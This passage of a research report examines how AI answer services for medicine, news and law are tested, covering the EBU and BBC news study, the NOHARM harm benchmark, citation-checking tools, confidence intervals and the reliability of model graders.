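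None of the authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and Feng ran the analysis without knowing which system was which. But the company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin. Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can check the citations, which nobody can do with the NYU questions.

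The two studies' findings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Each study took its questions from users of a system that then performed well on them. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. Not every doctor divides questions between the tools that way. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for a simple lookup, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. However, OpenEvidence got a dose wrong in the Wisconsin study.

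Physicians in Feng and colleagues' study also preferred OpenEvidence on 187 HealthBench questions, so the choice of questions does not fully explain the change in results. Human graders and newer versions of some of the systems may account for it. AI graders alone probably do not explain it, because when three general models repeated the physicians' comparisons on OpenEvidence users' questions, they generally also ranked OpenEvidence best, though GPT-5.5 showed a marked preference for its own answers.

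Neither study can isolate what licensed journals contribute, since the services differ from general models in much more than their sources.

### Severe errors are often omissions

A third group, the research network ARISE, tested how often the answers could hurt someone. Its members include Stanford physicians, and it built its test, NOHARM, from more than 1,000 questions that doctors had sent to specialists. In July 2026 results reported by Palmer, four clinical services (OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health) made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. Doximity advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence, although the differences among the four services were not statistically significant.

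This is the best independent result for clinical services so far, but it does not cover UpToDate Expert AI. Wolters Kluwer told Palmer that it evaluates requests for research access carefully, and Bonis pointed instead to the company's own validation framework.

Most of the severe errors were omissions of a critical recommendation. Checking citations would not reveal these, because citation recall and precision cover only the claims that an answer makes. An answer can score perfectly on both and still leave out a test that the patient urgently needs.

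### A perfect exam score

*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence's model Darwin became the first to score 100% on MedQA in September 2026. Two months earlier, Nadler had told Palmer that researchers who wanted access to OpenEvidence could not use multiple-choice tests.

Nadler's earlier position was better, at least for judging a reference service. A MedQA question has one settled answer among a few options, and a model can pick it from memory without opening a document. A model that answered every question correctly but attached an irrelevant paper to each answer would score 100% on the test with a citation precision of zero.

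Doctors also ask OpenEvidence for things that no licensing exam covers. One question in the set that Feng and colleagues released asks what percentage of patients in a particular rectal cancer trial had stage N2 disease. General medical knowledge is of little help here, so the service has to find the report of that trial and copy the right number from it.

Exam-style tests remain common because they are cheap to run and easy to score. OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare* summarizes a review by Bedi and colleagues, who found that almost 45% of studies tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing questions, and only 5% used real patient data.

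### What EvidenceGrade adds

In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which uses a language model to give each answer a letter grade based on factors such as the design of the cited studies and the strength of their results. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, explains that EvidenceGrade adapts GRADE, the method that the World Health Organization and many guideline panels use to rate how certain a body of evidence is.

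A citation to a small observational study looks the same on the screen as one to a large randomized trial, and a model may describe both with equal confidence. Expert panels have rated the evidence for only a small fraction of the questions doctors ask, so the feature's automatic grades could be useful even if they are rough.

A grade for the quality of a study does not show whether the study supports the claim it is cited for. For example, an answer might recommend a drug for pregnant patients and cite a large, careful trial that excluded them. The trial deserves a high rating for its design, but it does not support the recommendation. The full GRADE method lowers a rating when the patients studied differ from those in question, so a faithful automatic version might catch this. However, it would first have to recognize the mismatch, and the miscarriage answer in the Wisconsin study was wrong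 because OpenEvidence failed to do that. A model that misreads a study when it writes the answer may misread it again when it assigns the grade.

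## How well are news sources represented in AI answers?

Dow Jones and LexisNexis sell AI services that answer questions from licensed news articles, but their announcements give no error rates. Independent tests of these services are scarce, so the best outside evidence is about general assistants such as ChatGPT, which search the open web. Only some of these assistants' faults would disappear if they searched a closed archive instead.

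### How an article gets into Factiva's summaries

Many publishers had licensed their articles to Factiva long before Dow Jones introduced its AI feature, Smart Summary, so Dow Jones asked them for additional permission to use the articles in AI. The summaries exclude articles from publishers who have not signed an AI agreement, according to Nieman Lab's *Dow Jones negotiates AI usage agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers* (2024).

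Dow Jones had about 2,000 publishing partners for AI licensing in the summer of 2024, nearly 4,000 at the November launch and nearly 5,000 by February 2025, according to Axios' *Dow Jones expands AI marketplace to nearly 5,000 publishers* (2025). Axios put Factiva's total at more than 30,000 sources, so the roughly 8,000 licensed by January 2026 are probably only about a quarter. An AI summary may therefore leave out a report that an ordinary search of the same database would find.

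Factiva has usually paid publishers when a user opens an article, but a user who reads a summary may learn what the article says without opening it. Traci Mabrey, who ran Factiva at the time, told Nieman Lab that her team was developing ways to measure which pieces of reporting end up in an answer, so that it could pay for "chunks of data". *AI content licensing lessons from Factiva and TIME* (Patterson, 2025) describes other AI companies' payment schemes, which include flat fees for training, payments per use, and a Perplexity program that gives publishers a share of the advertising revenue from each page it cites. None of these schemes, as described, ties payment to whether the answer represents the article correctly.

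Dow Jones tracks the use of articles by labeling each one by company, person, subject and keyword, with more than 3,000 possible labels. Mabrey writes in *How Dow Jones is tackling AI copyright challenges* that the archive grows by 600,000 articles a day. Dow Jones uses the labels to tell a publisher when and how often an article has appeared in a summary. They also help the company enforce limits, such as a ban on use in certain countries.

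Mabrey says users need to be able to trace each sentence to its source. The summaries that Dow Jones calls traceable have only a list of links beneath them, so if a summary draws on twenty articles, a reader who doubts one sentence may have to look through all of them.

Publishers have even less control when customers build their own tools. Dow Jones also sells licensed articles to companies that want to run their own chatbots and research software. In August 2026 Reuters began offering its archive, which goes back to 1987, through Snowflake, an online marketplace for business data (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Reuters opens 39 years of news archives to AI buyers on Snowflake*). A publisher that sells its archive this way can vouch for the articles, but the accuracy of an answer also depends on the customer's software.

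### Nexis+ AI and its stricter definition of hallucination

In July 2024, LexisNexis launched Nexis+ AI, a service for business researchers that is separate from its legal service. The Associated Press and the newspaper chains Gannett and McClatchy were among the first publishers to license their articles to it for royalties, according to Tech Brew's *LexisNexis taps news outlet deals for AI business research tool* (2024). The service retrieves these articles and uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI to answer questions, but LexisNexis does not train models on the articles.

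*Nexis+ AI Business Intelligence Platform* advertises more than 20,000 licensed sources. That figure may include company data as well as news, so it is hard to compare with Factiva's 8,000. Answers come with linked citations, and users also get an ordinary list of search results from LexisNexis's whole news collection, which makes it easier to notice what an answer has left out. The service can also draft reports from passages users have saved, including passages from the open web, so a report may draw on more than licensed articles.

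Snehit Cherian, the chief technology officer for the Nexis products, told Tech Brew that LexisNexis treats anything the model adds to the retrieved text as a hallucination, "even if it is factual or correct". Computer scientists call this standard faithfulness, and it is much stricter than the company's promise about links in its legal service. The company calculates a "faithfulness score" for answers and has people review a random sample, but Tech Brew reports no results from either check.

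### The EBU and BBC study

The best independent test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Some broadcasters added questions about local news, which brought the total to 3,062 answers in 14 languages.

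Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their websites but lifted those blocks for the test.

Journalists then rated each answer without knowing which assistant had written it. They called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The table gives the results for the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

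| Criterion | What the journalists assessed | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the answer's sources support its claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether facts and quotations are right | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer makes clear what is opinion, and whose | 6% |
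| Editorializing | Whether the answer adds opinions that seem to come from the broadcaster | 6% of answers that used its content |
| Any of these | | 45% |

The share with any problem at all, including minor ones, was 81%.

The 45% figure warrants some caution because the journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for readers, and the EBU was already pressing regulators to act. The study also did not rate articles by human journalists on the same scale, so it is hard to know what a good score would be. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% among the broadcasters, perhaps partly because some journalists were stricter than others.

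### Gemini was accurate but badly sourced

The assistants differed far more in sourcing than in accuracy. The next table separates facts from quotations, which the accuracy figure above combines. Its figures for facts, quotations and context come from the EBU and BBC's published counts.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations (among answers that had any) | Context |
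|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |

Gemini had by far the highest rate of sourcing problems but the lowest rate of significant factual problems, so it would have ranked first in a test that checked only facts.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited a broadcaster or another source in a way that was wrong or impossible to check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the causes of the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led there. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have named the broadcaster because the prompt asked for that broadcaster's sources. If so, the test caused some of these errors, and Gemini may do better in ordinary use.

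Gemini also raises the averages considerably. Without it, the share of answers with a significant sourcing problem falls from 31% to 18%, and the share with any significant problem falls from 45% to about 34%.

### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and problems with context from 22% to 13%. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance, since the rounds covered just 362 and 237 answers.

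The two rounds also differed in ways that could bias the comparison. The first used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger. But the second round was less likely to include developing stories, which are difficult for assistants, so the improvement may also have been smaller.

All four assistants have changed since then. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have repeated the study. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey were using chatbots for news.

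Chatbots look better in a newer test, though it measured something different, whether they correct false stories. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news websites, wrote questions around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught that falsehood, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Across 30 questions, the six chatbots mostly corrected the false stories and did better than four search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

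A chatbot that rejects a false story may still cite poor sources in other answers. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were presenting content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

### What a closed archive prevents

Many of the sourcing problems in the EBU and BBC study came from the open web. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. ChatGPT used a Reddit discussion to explain why people in eastern Germany vote for the AfD, a far-right party. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that the army's intelligence service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. Three of the assistants also invented links, some to pages on the broadcasters' own sites.

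In a closed archive, the publisher chooses the sources and can take every link from its own records. A website that imitates a well-known newspaper cannot get in unless the publisher licenses it by mistake.

Subscribers may also be able to read articles that others cannot. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page, which attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and linked to a paywalled *Le Monde* article. A subscriber to an archive that included *Le Monde* could have opened the article and checked the claim.

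This advantage may grow as publishers close their sites to AI companies. Dow Jones now blocks bots by default from its consumer sites, including the *Wall Street Journal*'s, according to Editor and Publisher's *Dow Jones disallows bots by default as publishers demand control*. An assistant without a license may then have to rely on secondhand accounts. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions were Wikipedia pages. The EBU and BBC think this may be because CBC/Radio-Canada and several other Canadian media organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but they could not confirm it.

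Licensed sources are not always independent. Dow Jones lists *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state magazine, among the publications licensed for its AI tools. A researcher may have good reasons to read it, but a summary that combined it with independent reporting would need to identify the claims that came from the magazine.

### What it leaves

In the EBU and BBC study, 15% of answers that referred to a broadcaster's own content misrepresented it with a significant error of fact or quotation. Of the study's results, this one comes closest to the situation inside a closed archive. The broadcasters were professional news organizations that had unblocked their sites, so better access would probably not have prevented many of these errors. The figure is only a rough guide, because Gemini often named a broadcaster without linking to any of its pages.

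The study did not compare publishers with licensing deals to those without, so it cannot show whether a deal improves how an assistant cites a publisher. If a deal only provides access, the assistant could still misread the articles.

AI answers sometimes alter quotations. During a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, the BBC quoted a union leader, Sharon Graham, as saying that members could not afford "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity cited the BBC article but changed her words to "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation", still in quotation marks. It also added two quotations that appear in none of its sources. A publisher with the full text could use software to catch such changes, but this would not help when an accurate quotation is attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT said that President Zelensky of Ukraine had called a minerals deal "balanced and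 fair", although the article it cited correctly attributed the description to his economy minister.

AI answers can also present opinion as fact. Copilot stated that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview in which a Czech politician gave that opinion. Perplexity's answer about why people hate Tesla relied partly on a satirical column without disclosing this. Licensed newspapers also carry interviews, columns and satire. Labeling each article by type would help with satire, but ordinary news reports also quote people's opinions.

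Outdated stories may be an even bigger problem in a large archive. Copilot told the BBC that a trial of a bird flu vaccine was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Factiva gives weight to recent articles when it ranks them, which should prevent some of these errors. Combining reports from different days of the same event is harder. When the broadcasters asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, 47% of answers had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A news archive keeps both early and later death tolls, and each was an accurate report of what officials knew on the day.

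An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The omission made the share look like 11% instead of 86%. Both numbers in the answer came from the source, so a check that looked only for material from outside the source, like the one Cherian describes, could miss the error.

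The final problem is syndication, in which a news agency sells one report to many outlets. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists 38 ways assistants fail, including crediting syndicated content to the wrong organization. Factiva licenses the Associated Press as well as newspapers that have carried its reports, so the same report could be in the archive under several names. A summary might credit a newspaper for the agency's work, and the royalty might then go to the wrong company. The summary might also cite five copies of one report as though five newsrooms had confirmed it. All five links would open real articles that supported the claim, so a reader would have to compare the articles to notice the duplication.

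## How can such a service be tested fairly?

In the summer of 2026, one study ranked OpenEvidence below general models and another ranked it above them. Each study took its questions from people who already used a system that did well. Thomson Reuters and the Stanford and Yale researchers reported accuracy figures for Westlaw that differed by almost 50 percentage points. Such disagreements come largely from how testers choose questions, grade answers and count errors, so a careful tester sets those methods before seeing any results.

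### Choosing the questions

A tester needs a random sample of users' questions to estimate how often a service fails in ordinary use, but usually only the vendor has those questions. Finding the service's weaknesses requires hard questions, such as ones that involve recent changes in the law, disagreements between courts, or false premises.

Suppose a service gets 5% of routine questions wrong and 33% of hard ones. If one question in ten is hard, users will see errors in 7.8% of answers. A test with equal numbers of each would find errors in 19%. Both figures are correct, but a reader can convert one into the other only if the tester reports the two groups separately and the vendor discloses what its customers ask. Magesh and colleagues want vendors to disclose this. They add that the mix of questions depends partly on a service's reputation, presumably because people stop asking a tool the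 questions they have heard it gets wrong.

Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest pairing each question with a near-identical one whose answer may differ. In their example, someone who loses to a federal agency has 60 days to appeal, but someone who loses to a private company has 30. A service that always answered 60 days would look reliable if the test included only the question about the agency.

The tester should also fix the questions in advance and disclose any later changes. Magesh and colleagues registered their questions publicly, but they had already tried one on a service, and they later reworded a few to get more factual answers. They marked the reworded questions in their published data and found that leaving them out made little difference to the results.

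### Grading the answers

A tester who writes a rubric first has to decide in advance how to score the awkward cases. Magesh and colleagues counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, though they acknowledged that a lawyer might still find the case a useful starting point. Another tester could reasonably score it differently, but should make that choice before seeing which product it benefits.

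The grader who rechecked a sample of their labels had only their written rubric to go on, and agreed on 41 of 48 answers, or 85%. Two people choosing among three labels will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The graders' kappa was 0.77, which implies chance agreement of about 37% and is good for such difficult material. But graders who disagree on seven of 48 answers cannot reliably separate two products whose scores differ by a point or two.

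Refusals need to be counted separately, since a service can avoid errors by declining to answer. But some refusals are right. On false-premise questions, Magesh and colleagues credited a refusal if the service reported finding no relevant sources.

Taranukhin and Shwartz would also record whether a service should have answered, narrowed its answer, asked for a missing fact, warned the user, corrected a mistake or declined. In one of their examples, a tenant with no heating asks how many days they have to file a claim but doesn't say where the home is. The best response explains the usual steps for requesting a repair and asks for the location and the date the landlord received notice. An answer of "30 days" has no basis, and a flat refusal is safe but unhelpful. A test that scores only right answers, wrong answers and refusals has no category for the best response.

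### How much 200 questions can show

Even a well-designed test gives only an estimate, because another set of similar questions would produce a somewhat different score. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* questions, an approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For the Stanford test's 17% rate on 202 questions, the formula gives a margin of ±5 points. The formula is unreliable when there are few or no errors, so the last two rows of the table use other standard methods. The result for 22 questions is hypothetical, but the Stanford test did have 22 false-premise questions.

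| Errors found | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 17% of 202 answers | 12% to 22% |
| 33% of 202 answers | 27% to 39% |
| 4 of 22 answers | 7% to 39% |
| 0 of 200 answers | 0% to 1.5% |

The gap between Westlaw's 33% hallucination rate and Lexis+ AI's 17% is too large to attribute to chance. Results for small groups of questions are much less certain. Narrowing the confidence interval around 17% to two percentage points either side would take about 1,350 questions, which is a lot of work for expert graders.

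Even a perfect score doesn't show that a service makes no errors. A service with a true error rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of answering 200 questions without a mistake. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of questions gives a rough upper limit for the true rate, so no errors in 50 questions is consistent with a rate as high as 6%.

These calculations account only for sampling error. They do not correct for test questions that are unlike the user's own or for a grader who misunderstands the law.

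The tester has to say whether an error rate refers to claims or to whole answers. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, chance of containing at least one error. With 20 claims the chance is 33%, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy in both cases.

Errors are not fully independent, since one misread case can make several sentences wrong. In the tests of experimental legal systems by Das and colleagues, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer and got 1.5% of them wrong. If those errors had been independent, about 24% of its answers would have contained at least one, but 20% did. The simple formula is a decent guide, but a tester should directly count both the wrong claims and the answers that contain them.

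### Can a language model do the grading?

Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that carefully grading a 250-question legal test would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. Many researchers therefore have a language model grade the answers.

Some results on using models as graders are encouraging. *BriefMe* (2025), a set of tasks based on legal briefs, reports small studies that rated the quality of grades given by a model and by human assessors. For summaries of legal arguments, the model's grades received an average rating of 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.4 to 4.2 for the human assessors. Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. In *BenGER* (2026), a test on German law, the highest and lowest human grades for the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average, while a model grader's average grade was almost identical to that of the humans.

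Average scores can match even when there are errors on individual answers. *BenGER* tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer, using one expert's grades as the standard. It passed on solutions written by people but failed on solutions written by models. The result is tentative because there were only five reviewers, but the failure is more relevant to legal research services, since their answers are written by models.

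Model graders have also missed legal weaknesses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, graded models' answers to a Polish legal exam more generously than the official committee did, even though it had the grading criteria and the correct analysis. It agreed with the committee fairly well on style but gave much higher marks for logic and the use of legal provisions.

Newer models can identify an omission and still give it little weight. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion but omitted the decisive section of the law. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it between 5.5 and 6. Claude's explanation identified the missing section but called the reasoning acceptable. The models' close agreement could give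 a false impression of precision, because the human examiners disagreed about how much the omission mattered.

Model graders can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on questions about statutes, a model grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The grader failed an answer that the humans had passed in 10.8% of cases, and passed one that they had failed in only 0.9%. As a result, GPT-4o scored 62% with the model grader and 72% with the human raters. The raters were two of the study's authors, but they had official answers to compare with.

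If a tester knows how often the grader errs, it is possible to correct for this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people grade a sample as well, to find the share of good answers the model passes (its sensitivity) and the share of bad answers it fails (its specificity). The corrected accuracy is then

(share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

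The figures in *Beyond Case Law* give a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97% for the grader. If that grader passed 50% of another service's answers, the service's accuracy, corrected for grading errors, would be about 57%.

This assumes the grader makes the same mistakes on both services. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming this without evidence, and recommends reporting the grader's error rates separately for each system if they differ. When two services are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the worse one ahead.

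No correction helps much if the grader lacks the necessary evidence. Magesh and colleagues graded by hand partly because the cited document often does not reveal the error. For instance, a later case may have replaced the one cited, and a model given only the answer and the cited case will mark the answer as correct.

For now, it is sensible to have a model find claims and suggest grades, and to have experts grade a random sample and every claim that could do serious harm. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) describe a prototype that divides the work in a similar way. In their example, a summary gives the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million, but the cited testimony mentions only the amount, not life insurance. The software marks the citation as insufficient and leaves the decision to the lawyer. They have not yet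 tested how much the prototype helps.

### An incomplete list of real citations

Software can check whether a cited source exists by looking it up in a list, but it may wrongly count a real source as fabricated if the list has gaps. Because of such gaps, Ovcharov got a hallucination rate of 15% to 21% with a small index of Ukrainian citations, but 0.1% to 1.1% for the same answers with a large one.

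The small index had obvious gaps. One answer about customs violations cited all six articles of the chapter on that subject, but none was in the index, so the answer scored zero.

Ovcharov's index contained a legal provision only if at least one court decision in the index cited it. If an index includes a fraction *p* of all citation records, a provision that courts have cited *k* times has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ of appearing in it. The small index had about 0.14% as many records as the large one. At that rate, a provision with 1,000 citations would have a 76% chance of appearing, and one with 100 citations would have only a 13% chance. A model could therefore lose points for citing a provision that is correct but rarely cited.

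Ovcharov used this formula to simulate indexes of different sizes. On average, his estimates for the small index were within about two percentage points of the models' actual scores. All four models scored within five points of their final results only once the index had about 9.6 million records, 20 times as many as the small index.

With the large index, nearly every citation passed, so the test could no longer rank the models. Ovcharov concludes that a large index is good for catching invented article numbers but not for comparing systems. He thinks the more important errors are citations of real provisions for the wrong point or date, which his test did not measure.

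Ovcharov works for LEX AI, a company whose service searches the same court decisions he used to build the index. An earlier version of his study ranked that service first. He has since removed it from the comparison because the test rewarded it for using the same collection as the answer key. A publisher that checked its service against its own database would face the same problem, because any case missing from the database would be missing from both the service and the answer key.

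He also can't repeat the original test, because a routine update overwrote the small index. Anyone who tests citations this way should save a copy of the index and report its size and date.

### Does the source apply here and now?

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a standard, "legal warrant", to address the errors that checking only whether a source exists would miss. The source must also be current and apply to the user's situation, so the grader needs to know the place, court, date and stage of the case as well as the question.

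Grading starts by picking out the claims that matter, such as those that could change what a user does. The grader links each one to its source, checks it against a saved copy of the law for the relevant date, and labels the support. Since a wrong deadline does more harm than a wrong detail of legal history, the tester also assigns each claim a weight before the test:

weighted error = weight of the unsupported claims / weight of all claims

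Suppose an answer has four correct background statements, each with a weight of 1, and one wrong deadline with a weight of 5. The unweighted error rate is 1/5, or 20%, but the weighted rate is 5/9, or 56%. The weights are a matter of judgment, so Taranukhin and Shwartz ask testers to report how much the results depend on them. They would also give an answer no credit for its handling of a high-risk question if it presented an unsupported deadline as settled law.

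So far this is a proposal with a small demonstration. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 answers to six questions themselves and graded 42 pairs of claims and sources. Every answer, including the wrong ones, passed the checks for real and relevant sources, but they had designed the questions to produce that result. The demonstration shows that graders can apply the method, but it doesn't measure how often real services make these errors. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their approach would be less urgent if it rarely changed how real systems are ranked or diagnosed.

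Specifying place and date in test questions is worth the trouble, at least for legal services. One of a publisher's main advantages over a general chatbot is its records of what law is in force, where and since when, and a test without these details cannot show whether the service uses those records well.

### Repeating the test

Magesh and colleagues noticed answers changing during their study, especially those from Lexis+ AI. From outside, they could not tell whether the vendor had changed its own software or the underlying model. Some systems also give different answers to the same question on the same day, so a tester should ask at least some questions several times.

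Asking the same questions before and after an update makes a change easier to detect. Suppose a service gives 34 bad answers out of 202 before an update and 24 after it. With two separate sets of questions, a drop from 17% to 12% could easily be luck. But if the questions were the same and the update fixed 12 answers while breaking two, luck alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

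The vendor receives every question during the test, so it could fix those particular answers without fixing the underlying problem, or the questions could end up in a model's training data. To reduce these risks, Magesh and colleagues published only half of their questions. But the unpublished half has still passed through the vendors' systems, so each new round also needs some new questions.

### What vendors disclose and what they allow

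Vendors have published more about their testing methods than their results. Thomson Reuters has described the lawyers and tasks behind CoCoBench, and LexisNexis a faithfulness score and human reviews for Nexis+ AI. LexisNexis also advertised in 2024 that every prompt to its legal service went through at least five "crucial checkpoints", according to Magesh and colleagues, who found few technical details. Buyers can't tell from these descriptions how often an answer will be wrong.

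Outside testers face contractual limits as well as technical ones. LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026), in effect since June 5, prohibit automated access without written permission and access by other companies' AI agents. Without that permission, someone has to enter every question by hand, as Magesh and colleagues did. The terms also bar a customer from giving an account to an outside professional firm, although a contractor who works only for the customer may have one.

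Other clauses make grading harder. Customers may put LexisNexis material into an outside AI tool only for incidental use, not as part of a regular workflow. A tester who sent hundreds of cases to a model for grading might break that rule. Customers also may not keep copyrighted material for more than 90 days unless the law or a regulator requires it, which makes it harder to save sources for a later check. These rules address a publisher's legitimate concern by protecting the database from copying, but they also restrict honest testers.

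The legal AI company Harvey also bans automated scraping of its answers, in its *Platform Agreement* (2026). Its *Evaluation Terms of Service* (2026), which cover free trials, limit use to the customer's own business purposes and let the company end a trial at any time. These terms do not mention benchmarking, but they require confidentiality and incorporate a separate acceptable use policy. A researcher who plans to publish results would be wise to get written permission first.

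An independent body could avoid some of these problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long tested facial recognition software from many vendors, and Magesh and colleagues offer this as a model. In 2025 they found no trusted equivalent for legal AI. They also warn that audits run by vendors of facial recognition and hiring software have missed serious problems with accuracy and fairness.

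Bar associations in New York and California tell lawyers to understand the risks of the technology they use, but lawyers often depend on the vendor for the information they need to do so.

### What a buyer could ask for

A large customer could use its bargaining power to get a proper test before signing. It could ask for written permission to send questions automatically, bring in outside graders, keep the answers and sources for later comparison, and share the results. A vendor worried about copying could limit the number of questions and how the saved material is used.

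The buyer could also ask for the vendor's latest internal results, with the date and product version, the number and types of questions, and separate rates for errors, bad citations and refusals. If a model graded the answers, the vendor should be able to show how often experts disagreed with its grades. Without these details, a buyer can learn little from a claim of "90% accurate".

The buyer's own questions may be even more informative. A law firm could take 100 questions from its past research, including some where the obvious answer turned out to be wrong, and have lawyers who know the area grade the answers without seeing the product's name. It could then ask for notice of major updates and repeat part of the test after each one. LexisNexis' standard terms allow changes without notice, so the buyer would have to negotiate for it.

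Grading 100 answers would take 50 to 100 hours of expert time, at Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate of 30 to 60 minutes per question. A large firm can afford that, but a public defender's office probably can't. Magesh and colleagues report that Paul Weiss, a firm with more than $2 billion in annual revenue, evaluated Harvey internally but published no figures. Smaller buyers could split the cost through a bar association or a group of law libraries, if their contracts let them share the results.

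## Can software catch a bad citation?

Software can almost always detect that a cited case does not exist. It is much less reliable at judging whether the cited page supports the sentence that cites it. Giving it stricter instructions usually produces more false alarms. The best measurements come from two 2026 studies of American case law.

### What there is to check

Verma uses the example of *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision of a federal court in New York. After the case name, a lawyer would write "217 F.R.D. 309, 322". Here 217 is the volume, F.R.D. is the series of law reports, and 309 is the first page of the opinion. The pinpoint, 322, is the exact page that should support the writer's claim.

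The easiest thing to check is whether any case starts on page 309 of volume 217, and the next easiest is whether that case is *Zubulake*. Software can do both by looking up the reference in a list of known cases. Everything else requires the text of the opinion, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

If it has the source's text, ordinary software can search for a quotation's exact words. Checking a pinpoint citation is harder because the software needs data on where each printed page begins, and then a person or a model has to read the page and decide whether it supports the claim. Judging whether a sentence fairly states what the court decided may mean reading the whole opinion.

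Verma took the *Zubulake* citation from a real court filing. A lookup would have passed it because the case exists and the name matches the reference, but the filing quoted the opinion as saying "The duty to supervise is nondelegable", and those words do not appear in it.

### Looking up a citation

The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, and offers several free tools for checking citations. One of them, Citation Lookup, finds the case for a single citation. Developers can check a whole brief by sending its text to a separate service, which compares it with about 18.1 million citations, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. The collection had nearly ten million when the service started, according to the group's *Citation Lookup API* (2024).

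The service accepts about 50 pages at a time and looks up at most 250 citations per request. It reports whether each citation has no match, one match or several. For example, "1 H. 150" could refer to law reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York, and more than one of those series has a case at that page. The service does not look up statutes or law journals.

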